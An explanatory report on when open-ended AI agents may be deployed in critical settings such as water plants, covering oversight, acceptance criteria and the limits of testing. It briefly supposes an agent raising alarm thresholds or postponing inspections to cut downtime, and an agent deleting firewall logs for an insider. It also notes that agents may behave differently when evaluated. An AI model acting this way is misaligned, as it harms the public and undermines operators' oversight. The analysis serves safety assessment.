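# Deciding when an open-ended AI agent may be placed in critical environments

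## Open-ended agents, critical environments and the decision to deploy

An open-ended AI agent is a software system that pursues goals stated in ordinary language by choosing its own steps and tools. Most such agents combine a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, with software that lets the model's output change something in the world. Because the agent chooses its own steps, nobody can list in advance everything it will do. A critical environment is a setting where failure can cause death, serious damage or the loss of an essential service, such as a power grid, a water plant or a hospital. Before deploying an agent in such a setting, an organisation has to decide whether the agent is safe enough, for which tasks, and on what evidence. Engineers have made similar decisions about pumps, relays and control software for decades, but their methods mostly assume a machine whose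 job somebody can write down in full.

### A pressure controller and an agent told to "minimise downtime"

A pressure controller at a pumping station only compares a gauge reading with a set value, over and over, and adjusts the pump's speed according to the difference. Its designer can work out what it will do at every possible reading. It can still fail, since gauges stick and pumps seize, but an engineer can go through the ways it might fail and identify which of them produce a hazard. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a pressure high enough to burst the main.

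Suppose the station's manager instead gives an agent access to the station's computers and the instruction "minimise downtime". The instruction specifies a result but not how to achieve it, so the agent might bring a repair forward, order a spare part, write to a contractor, or run the pump more slowly to protect a worn bearing. It might also postpone an inspection that requires stopping the pump, or raise the threshold of an alarm that keeps shutting the pump down. These last two actions do reduce downtime, at least for a while, and the instruction does not rule them out. A good engineer would know not to take them, and a good model probably would too, most of the time. But the manager cannot confirm that the agent will avoid such actions by checking its functions one by one, because no complete list of them exists.

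A traditional controller and an open-ended agent both run in a loop. The controller applies the same rule on every pass. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's loop, in which it observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, issues a command or calls a tool, updates its memory, and repeats until it meets an end condition. The agent can compose a new sequence of actions and change its tactics while it runs, which, according to the paper, makes it more useful than traditional automation but also more varied in its failures. Mistakes can also build up from one pass to the next, and some actions are irreversible.

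### Two senses of "open-ended"

In the example above, the goal is open-ended because the instruction leaves the agent to decide most of what to do. Researchers also call a system open-ended if it never stops learning or producing new behaviour.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition of this continuing novelty. A system turns out a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, strategies or actions, and an observer tries to predict later ones from those already seen. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system shows novelty if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error:

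E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

An observer who stops studying the system at time t will therefore always meet something harder to predict further on. The system is learnable if a longer history always helps, so that for any t < t′ < T

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An open-ended system has to meet both conditions. Television static doesn't meet both, because once the observer has learned that it is uniform noise, no later frame is more surprising than an earlier one.

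A system can be open-ended in either sense without being open-ended in the other. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could then learn from. But its goal was to win at Go, and anyone can list the legal moves. Language models are their example of a system that is not open-ended, since developers typically train them on a fixed dataset, and an observer who had modelled that dataset would eventually stop being surprised. They concede that periodic retraining and the dependence of a model's output on the text it receives both weaken this argument. Even so, a frozen model with no lasting memory can take the instruction "minimise downtime" and do many things that its owner did not foresee. The term "open-ended agent" therefore refers to the goal, whether or not the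 system also keeps learning.

Continuing novelty still matters for safety. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the formal definition and treats safety as something that can lapse. Let h(A) be the harm that artifact A does and M_t what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk is then R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t], and an artifact passes if its risk is no greater than some threshold ε. A safety certificate fails over time when one artifact passes and a later, more novel one does not. The formula describes how a certificate can expire, but not how often this happens. Sheth and colleagues also grant that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. They place today's agents on a continuum, with static models at one end and agents that carry memory from task to task some way along it. An agent's position depends partly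 on its configuration. Its builder can freeze the model, wipe the memory after each task and stop the agent from editing its own instructions, though none of these measures makes the goal less open.

### Where in a plant an agent might work

An environment is critical when failure there would have serious consequences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, compares a bank, where a faulty model might send someone a needless fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a faulty control system might cut off the power or water. The comparison somewhat understates the harm a faulty model could do at a bank, but it shows why the same error rate can be tolerable in one place and not in another.

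Where the agent works inside the utility also matters. Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to sort an industrial site's equipment into levels, from the devices that touch the physical process up to the company's office network. The equipment and software that control physical processes are called operational technology (OT). In joint guidance on AI in OT, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies from several countries give examples of established and potential AI uses at each level.

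| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train models or to reveal deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process automatically | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and supervisory software for one process or line | Models that notice early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
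| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems and data archives covering all or part of a site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of plant data, threat detection |

The pressure controller belongs at level 1. According to the guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The agencies add that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology. An agent told to minimise downtime would probably start on the business network, where the work orders and spare-parts catalogues are kept.

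The level is only a rough guide to the danger. An agent on the business network that has a password to the supervisory software can, in practice, act at level 2. An agent without that password can still reorder the maintenance schedule so that a pump fails a month later.

### Degrees of authority

Authority is what the agent may do without a person's approval. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, describe a range from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes the state of the world. In a plant this gives three degrees:

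- **Advising.** The agent tells the operator that pump 3 needs a new bearing, and the operator decides what to do about it.
- **Acting after approval.** The agent prepares the command that takes pump 3 out of service, and the command goes through once the operator has approved it.
- **Acting alone.** The agent takes pump 3 out of service, and the operator may learn of it afterwards from the log.

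The boundaries are less firm in practice. An operator who approves dozens of requests in a shift, nearly all of them sensible, may stop reading them closely, and then an agent that formally needs approval is close to acting alone. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Approval also doesn't make an irreversible action reversible, which is presumably why Zhu and Cai pair approval with reversibility in the middle of their range.

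An agent's authority is separate from its ability because, as Zhu and Cai point out, a model that reasons well may have no power to act, and a weak model may hold broad credentials. They also distinguish authority from how long the agent's goals, memory and credentials last, and from how directly its actions affect systems that nobody can reset.

### Developer, integrator and deployer

Three parties are usually involved in deploying an agent. The developer trains the underlying model. The integrator builds the model into an agent with tools, memory and permissions. The deployer, such as a utility or hospital, uses the agent in its own operations. One company may fill two or all three of these roles.

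Zhu and Cai's notation makes the division clearer. They treat an agent in use as a system S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the "harness" of software around it, E the environment it acts in, and U the user or institution that delegates the authority. Roughly, the developer supplies M, the integrator supplies H, and the deployer controls E and is U. Safety depends on the behaviour of the whole system. Zhu and Cai cite research on SWE-agent, a coding agent, which found that the design of the commands and feedback available to a model materially changed what it did. A developer therefore cannot tell from testing M alone, however thoroughly, how the agent will behave with a particular harness in a particular plant. S does not include the people who drink the water, and Zhu and Cai stress that such people bear the consequences without having delegated any authority.

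The decision to deploy is a yes or no to one version of one agent, at one place in the plant, for stated tasks and with stated authority. The decision maker needs an acceptance criterion, which sets how much risk, and what kind, is acceptable for deployment. A safety case usually presents the evidence, as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. One side must also carry the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce that evidence and persuade the decision maker. If the evidence falls short, the other side wins by default.

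### Four assumptions under strain

Ordinary safety engineering leans on four assumptions about the machine. They hold well for the pressure controller and less well for the agent.

Hazard analysis starts from a complete list of functions. For each function, the analyst asks what happens if the machine performs it too late, too strongly, at the wrong moment or not at all. The analyst can list an agent's tools but can hardly list all the ways the agent might use them. An agent with twenty tools and a plan of ten steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, about ten trillion, not counting the different instructions it could pass to each tool. Most of those sequences are nonsense and many of the rest are harmless, so the number overstates the difficulty. But it shows why Sheth and colleagues think that designers cannot list the failures of such systems beforehand, and why they prefer to manage risk continuously.

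The operating envelope is the conditions and range of actions for which somebody has shown the system to be safe. Al-Refai and colleagues describe how standards such as ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, handle it: the designer defines the domain in which the system may operate, and the system detects when it has left that domain and falls back to a safe behaviour. For the controller, the envelope is a few ranges of pressure, flow and temperature, and gauges can show when the water has left them. But much of an agent's input is text, including work orders, emails and fault reports, and no instrument measures whether a fault report is unlike anything in the agent's tests.

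Engineers also expect to repeat a test and get the same result. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that the builders of language models usually add some randomness to the output, so the same input can produce different responses. Setting the randomness to zero would only partly help, because a working agent rarely meets exactly the same input twice, and small differences early in a long task can grow into large ones. Repetition also matters for measuring reliability. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a set of service tasks on which an agent that sometimes succeeded could look much less reliable when it had to succeed consistently across repeated trials.

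The last assumption is that the version stays the same. A controller's program doesn't change until somebody replaces it, and that person knows to test the new one. An agent can change in several ways at once. The developer may update the model, the integrator may rewrite the instructions or add a tool, and the agent may add to its own memory. The plant also changes. Even if the agent stays the same, a change in the production process can be enough to cause what the agencies' guidance calls "model drift", the loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data.

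Human operators also violate all four assumptions. Nobody can list everything an operator might do, and operators change from year to year, yet plants rely on them. This suggests that training, supervision and gradual trust have a place alongside engineering analysis. But plants have a very long record of human operators, and one operator's bad habit mostly affects only one control room. A flaw in a model would be present in every plant that used a copy of it.

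### How far agents have entered critical sectors

Pendleton and colleagues, writing in December 2026, believe that AI is rapidly becoming essential to the operation of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. They also expect AI to gradually replace human labour, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. However, their claim covers AI of every kind, and most of the AI that utilities now use is not an open-ended agent.

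Reports from the power industry describe narrower tools. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not determine afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. Public funding also supports uses closer to the control room. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

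For agents in particular, the most direct account is *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), written by two engineers at ACS, a company that builds industrial control systems. They write that most industrial deployments still only monitor and notify. A typical agent might detect that a machine's failures follow its number of operating cycles rather than the calendar, and suggest a new maintenance schedule for an operator to consider. They expect that agents will next make recommendations that engineers test in simulated plants, and they treat agents that rewrite control logic in real time as a longer-term prospect. The article offers no survey figures, so it is best read as informed testimony. It also reports that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems.

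Regulators do not have a full count of AI uses either. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, an inventory of every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists some of the uses already public, including predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation. The order defines an AI system as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so the inventory would include both a demand forecast and an agent that acts alone. The commission will not learn how much authority these systems have unless the utilities also state what each one may do without approval.

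## How safe is safe enough

Even with a complete inventory of AI uses, a regulator would need an acceptance criterion to decide which to allow. A utility considering its own agent would need one too. Engineers and regulators have used four kinds: a numerical limit on risk, a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a comparison with the people or system being replaced, and a rule that excludes some tasks because of the harm a failure could cause. These can lead to different decisions about the same agent.

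### The water utility's agent

Suppose a water utility wants an agent to run its treatment plants more cheaply. The agent reads sensor data, weather forecasts, electricity prices and work orders, and it may change pump schedules and chlorine doses without a person's approval. The utility worries most about a chlorine overdose. Assume, for illustration, that it sets a limit of one overdose per 10,000 plant-years, counting only overdoses that injure people who drink the water.

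A plant-year is one plant running for one year. The target allows one harmful overdose in 10,000 years at a single plant, or one every ten years across a thousand plants. The target covers only overdoses. Too little chlorine lets germs through, so an agent that kept every dose low could meet the target and still make people ill. A real utility would need a separate limit for underdosing, and probably another for loss of pressure.

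### A numerical ceiling

The utility's target is a numerical ceiling. A big advantage of a ceiling is that the utility can set it before any results come in, and outsiders can then hold the utility to it. Engineers can also divide a ceiling among the parts of a plant and compare designs against it. However, existing ceilings differ in what counts toward them.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the limit of tolerable risk for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of society. HSE generally regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as insignificant. It also considers accidents that could kill 50 or more people at once intolerable if they are likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. That figure is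 based on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE offers all these numbers as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

The separate limit for large accidents matters for a water supply. Suppose, pessimistically, that a harmful overdose at a plant serving 50,000 people would kill one customer in a thousand. At the target frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, each customer's risk of death would be 1 in 10 million a year, a tenth of the level HSE regards as insignificant. But the accident would kill 50 people at once, and its frequency would be half of HSE's limit for such accidents, so the margin would be much smaller. HSE wrote that limit for major industrial sites, so it applies to a waterworks only by analogy.

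The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure rises too high. It assigns each function a "safety integrity level", which limits how often the equipment may fail to perform it (IEC, 1997). The limits depend on whether the function acts only when something goes wrong or works frequently or continuously.

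| Safety integrity level | Acts on demand: average probability of failing when needed | Works frequently or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A year has 8,760 hours, so one harmful overdose in 10,000 plant-years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If no other safeguard protected the customers, the agent itself would have to meet the strict end of level 3.

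IEC does not let an ordinary control system claim anything close to that. If nobody has built the system to the safety standard, its owner may not claim a rate better than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years. IEC (2003) repeats this limit in IEC 61511, the standard for process plants. At that rate the utility's agent would fail dangerously about 0.088 times a year, against a target of 0.0001:

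0.088 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 880

Protective layers would have to provide the remaining risk reduction. A protective layer is a separate device or program that blocks a dangerous action whatever the agent decides, such as a chlorine monitor that shuts off the dosing pump. If every dangerous failure would otherwise cause a harmful overdose, the layers could let through no more than about one in 880. A single level 2 function could just achieve this.

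IEC requires evidence even for the modest figure of 10⁻⁵. It accepts operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis that follows a recognised procedure, or an industry database on generic equipment. The owner of a new agent would struggle to supply any of these. The owner must also identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures of the control system and keep that system separate from the protective layers. An agent with a password to the chlorine monitor would not meet the separation requirement.

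Aviation has the strictest of the well-known limits on failure rates. A failure that would cause the loss of an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Certification guidance derives this figure from the accident record. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed an aircraft had about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate. The limit therefore applies to each condition, and engineers have to list the conditions before they can use it.

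Numerical ceilings are weakest at the step of listing the hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements; the faults were in the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. An agent can meet its ceiling for every listed hazard and still cause harm through an unlisted one, and the list is especially hard to complete for an open-ended agent.

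A numerical target can also make people think they know more than they do. IEC accepts that engineers can calculate reliability only for hardware, whose parts wear out at measurable rates. Design faults need qualitative judgement. When a language model misreads a work order, no part has worn out, so the utility can set a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the target gives it no way to calculate whether the agent meets it. Events this rare are also hard to test for.

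### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

A numerical ceiling on risk gives an agent's owner no reason to make the agent safer once it is under the ceiling. British law does, because it requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

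The test of whether a safety measure is "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing a risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave a measure out only after showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. As the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the test, the owner must still take a measure when the sacrifice is somewhat larger than the benefit.

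Suppose the water utility already meets its target of one harmful overdose in 10,000 plant-years, and that such an event would do harm worth £50 million. A second chlorine monitor would reduce the frequency to one in 100,000. The expected benefit at each plant is

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × £50 million = £4,500 a year

The utility would have to install a monitor costing £3,000 a year, even though it had already met its ceiling. It would probably have to install one costing £6,000 too, since £6,000 is not grossly more than £4,500. It could refuse one costing £500,000.

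The best argument for this criterion is that it adapts to new methods for controlling agents. These methods are changing quickly, so a fixed list of precautions would soon be out of date. The criterion also works, up to a point, without a good estimate of the risk. For example, the utility should install a cheap limit on the dosing pump whether the agent fails once in a hundred years or once in a thousand.

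Its weakness is that the best reasonable effort may not be good enough. If nobody knows how to make an agent reliable at some task, an unreliable agent could pass. HSE therefore combines it with a limit of tolerable risk. Above the limit, HSE normally rules an activity out whatever the benefits, and below it, HSE expects the owner to keep reducing the risk. The standard of protection can also vary from place to place. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for hazardous installations, allows that a measure required at a new plant may not be reasonably practicable at an existing one. Customers of an old waterworks might then get less protection than customers of a new one nearby.

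The ALARP judgment also depends heavily on which options the owner compares. If the utility assumes that it will use an agent, it will weigh only the precautions around that agent. If it also considers leaving chlorine dosing to the existing controller, the sacrifice is the money the agent would have saved on dosing, which may be small. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they turn to more complex AI. Keeping the existing controller may be the cheapest precaution, so an ALARP argument that leaves it out is incomplete.

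### Doing at least as well as the people replaced

The case for judging an agent against what it replaces is that people make mistakes too. If an agent would make fewer mistakes than the people who now set a water utility's chlorine doses, rejecting it for missing an absolute target leaves customers in greater danger. French railway engineers apply a similar principle to new systems, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), and Britain's law on self-driving vehicles uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard.

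The comparison needs a baseline, and for rare accidents the baseline may be nearly as uncertain as the agent's own record. A utility whose operators have never caused a harmful overdose cannot tell from that alone whether their rate is one in 500 plant-years or one in 50,000. The utility also has to decide what the agent would replace. An operator works with alarms, a colleague on the same shift and a supervisor who knows the plant, and some of these may disappear along with the operator's job. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that drawing a system's boundary around the equipment or the algorithm alone is a cause of failure in complex systems.

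Even with a good baseline, a better average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose the utility has 90 city plants and 10 rural ones, and the agent does worse at the rural plants because they have fewer sensors and less complete records.

| Plants | Harmful overdoses per 10,000 plant-years: operators | Harmful overdoses per 10,000 plant-years: agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 city plants | 2 | 0.5 |
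| 10 rural plants | 2 | 5 |
| Average of all 100 | 2 | 0.95 |

The agent halves the average rate and meets the utility's target, but rural customers face two and a half times their previous risk, and nobody consulted them. HSE recognises that a low average can hide higher risks for some people. Between 1994 and 1999, the average risk of death to the British public from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to count as insignificant. Gas deaths still caused public concern because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk.

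The timing of harm can also change. At the target rate, a thousand plants would have about ten harmful overdoses in a century. Operators would probably cause these one at a time, but if all the plants use the same model, one faulty update could cause all ten in an afternoon. Hospitals and emergency crews would then have a much harder job, even though the average rate would be the same.

Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that ASD's ACSC published in May 2026, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, whereas a human technician might have asked why the insider wanted them deleted.

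The utility could fix the comparison by requiring the agent to do no worse for any group of customers or any kind of harm. That rule seems fairer, but it is harder to show that the agent meets it. Each group will have fewer plants and fewer accidents, so the utility will know less about the customers it is trying to protect.

### What people say they will accept

Surveys suggest that many people want more than parity. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the benefit, current risk and acceptable risk of 30 activities and technologies. They generally considered current risks too high. The risks they perceived had little systematic relationship to the benefits, but they would accept more risk where they saw more benefit. A small sample from one organisation cannot represent the public, but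 the result is a reason not to assume that people accept a risk merely because they now live with it. Using human operators as the standard for safety comes close to making that assumption.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people and compared how readily they accepted the same range of accident frequencies from self-driving and human-driven vehicles. Respondents found the risk tolerable only if self-driving vehicles were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of them hoped for about a hundredth of the risk of current traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention a factor of 100 for autonomous vehicles but cite no study for it.

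If the utility's operators cause two harmful overdoses per 10,000 plant-years, an agent four to five times as safe would cause 0.4 to 0.5 over the same period, and an agent a hundred times as safe would cause 0.02. Both requirements come from the same survey. Answers about hypothetical risks are also a weak basis for a precise limit on risk, since few people have a feel for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and attitudes may soften with familiarity. Still, people can refuse a ride in a self-driving car far more easily than they can refuse their water supply, which is some reason to require more safety from the water agent than from the car.

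Bloomfield and Rushby argue that tolerable risk is a social and political choice that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. A survey therefore can't settle how much risk is tolerable. Here the utility benefits by saving on electricity, while the customers who drink its water bear the risk.

### Excluding tasks by consequence

A more cautious approach is to bar agents from tasks where a failure could do too much harm. The owner then doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would fail, which helps when nobody can produce a credible estimate. HSE accepts the principle that some consequences are too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

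The December 2025 advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC applies this approach to industrial control. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can fabricate plausible but false information, so they advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and setting thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI systems. But they caution that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

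On 1 May 2026, CISA, ASD's ACSC, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain released guidance specifically on AI agents (CISA, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

On a plain reading, this advice rules out letting the water agent set chlorine doses on its own. Pump schedules are harder to classify because their dangers are less obvious. Running a pump at night takes advantage of cheap electricity, but a schedule that lets the pressure fall too far can draw contaminated water into the pipes or leave firefighters without enough water. The utility has to analyse the hazards before it can call the task low-risk, so the exclusion saves less analysis than it appears to.

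The guidance is not entirely consistent about limiting agents to low-risk work. ASD's ACSC and the partner agencies observe that agents already support mission-critical capabilities in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies also recommend both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. Perhaps the agencies mean this as a fallback for organisations that go further than they advise.

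Excluding an agent also has a downside that is easy to overlook, because nobody records the overdoses the agent would have prevented. HSE reports a related criticism that rules putting equal protection first can lead to disproportionately costly decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Exclusion still seems the right starting point for chlorine dosing, because the existing controller works and the agent's main benefit is a lower electricity bill. The case for exclusion would be weaker at a plant with no trained operator available at night.

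### What would lift the exclusion

The agencies set no end date for the limit to low-risk tasks, and no test for removing it. They write that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. This is advice on planning a deployment, and it doesn't imply that the limit will lapse once the methods mature.

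Their criticisms of current evaluations do suggest what better evidence would look like. According to ASD's ACSC, results can change with minor differences in wording, vary from scenario to scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also behave differently when an evaluation is under way. For the water agent, better evidence would include the following:

- The agent chooses the same safe dose when a tester rewords the fault report without changing its meaning.
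- Its performance holds up across different plants, seasons, sensor faults and sets of tools, including the rural plants with patchy data.
- The testers predict in writing how the agent will behave at a real plant, and it then behaves that way.
- Its behaviour does not depend on whether it can tell that it is being tested.

If an agent met all four conditions, its test results would deserve a good deal of trust. The utility would still have to show that harmful overdoses happen no more than once in 10,000 plant-years, which is much harder.

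The utility could instead reduce the consequences of a failure. If a separate device stopped the pump from ever delivering a dose high enough to injure customers, the agent could not cause a harmful overdose by choosing the wrong dose. The utility would then mostly need evidence about the device, which engineers can assess using the methods of IEC 61508. The device would not prevent underdosing, and the utility would have to set the maximum dose carefully because dirty water after a storm may need an unusually high dose.

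The exclusion can also be lifted in stages. ASD's ACSC recommends that organisations increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw them. The water agent could begin by recommending doses, then make small changes within a narrow range, while larger changes still need an operator's approval. The utility should write down in advance what evidence would justify taking or reversing each step. Otherwise, it could accept a run of uneventful months as evidence even if the period was too short to show that the agent was safe.

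## What failure-free operation can show about rare disasters

Months of operation without an accident are weak evidence that such accidents happen only once in 10,000 years. The operating time needed for strong evidence is easy to calculate, and for most critical systems it is longer than anyone can wait.

### The rule of three

A trial is one unit of operation, such as a plant-year, an hour of flight or a single dosing decision. Suppose each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds for another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

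To have 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system with failure probability p would survive it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

The rule requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation, to show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The water utility allows its agent one harmful overdose in 10,000 plant-years, so it would need 30,000 failure-free plant-years, which would take 300 years with 100 plants. After one year without a harmful overdose at those 100 plants, the utility could be 95% confident only that the rate is below three in 100 plant-years, which is 300 times its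 target.

The 95% means that an agent that missed the target would have had at least a 95% chance of causing an accident during the trial. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the agent meets the target.

An agent that meets the safety target can also fail this test. One that exactly met the target would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 plant-years without a harmful overdose, and even one ten times safer would fail about one time in four. If one overdose did occur, the utility would need about 47,000 plant-years in total to reach the same confidence, assuming nobody changed the agent in response.

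### Why testing alone runs out

The best-known use of this calculation concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

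Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles of driving would be enough to test for them. Testing works well for failures that happen fairly often. In a year, a water utility could learn a good deal about how often its agent misreads a work order, but very little about how often it causes a poisoning.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, had reached a similar conclusion about flight software much earlier, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

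In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that if an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for t hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. A hundred plant-years without failure would therefore justify even odds of another hundred. They also cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Testing would almost never reveal any one of these faults, but a system with many of them could still fail quite often.

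According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

The 1993 argument was about what anyone can know in advance, so it is consistent with the extreme safety of airliners that run on software. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, himself calls the safety of scheduled air transport remarkable. A system may be as safe as its designers hoped, but the proof may come only after a great deal of use, and passengers bear the risk until then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, also rejected the claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system, the evidence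 engineers can collect about it and how much they already know about similar systems.

### What prior evidence can save

Assessors usually know something about an agent before testing it. The utility might know that engineers have checked the agent's dose limits thoroughly, or that a similar agent has worked well elsewhere. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results. The assessor writes down a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and each failure-free trial then shifts probability towards the lower rates. But hardly anyone has a justified opinion about every possible failure rate, and when testing has produced no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result.

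Conservative Bayesian inference asks less of the assessor. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to self-driving cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, a strict goal that the engineers aimed for, and a floor below which no rate is credible. Many priors fit those statements. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence after the test, and the assessor claims no more than that. If the test produces no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above the required limit p. After n failure-free trials, the confidence that the system meets the limit is

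c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p to human drivers' death rate and ε to a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the cars' death rate was no higher than ε would need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

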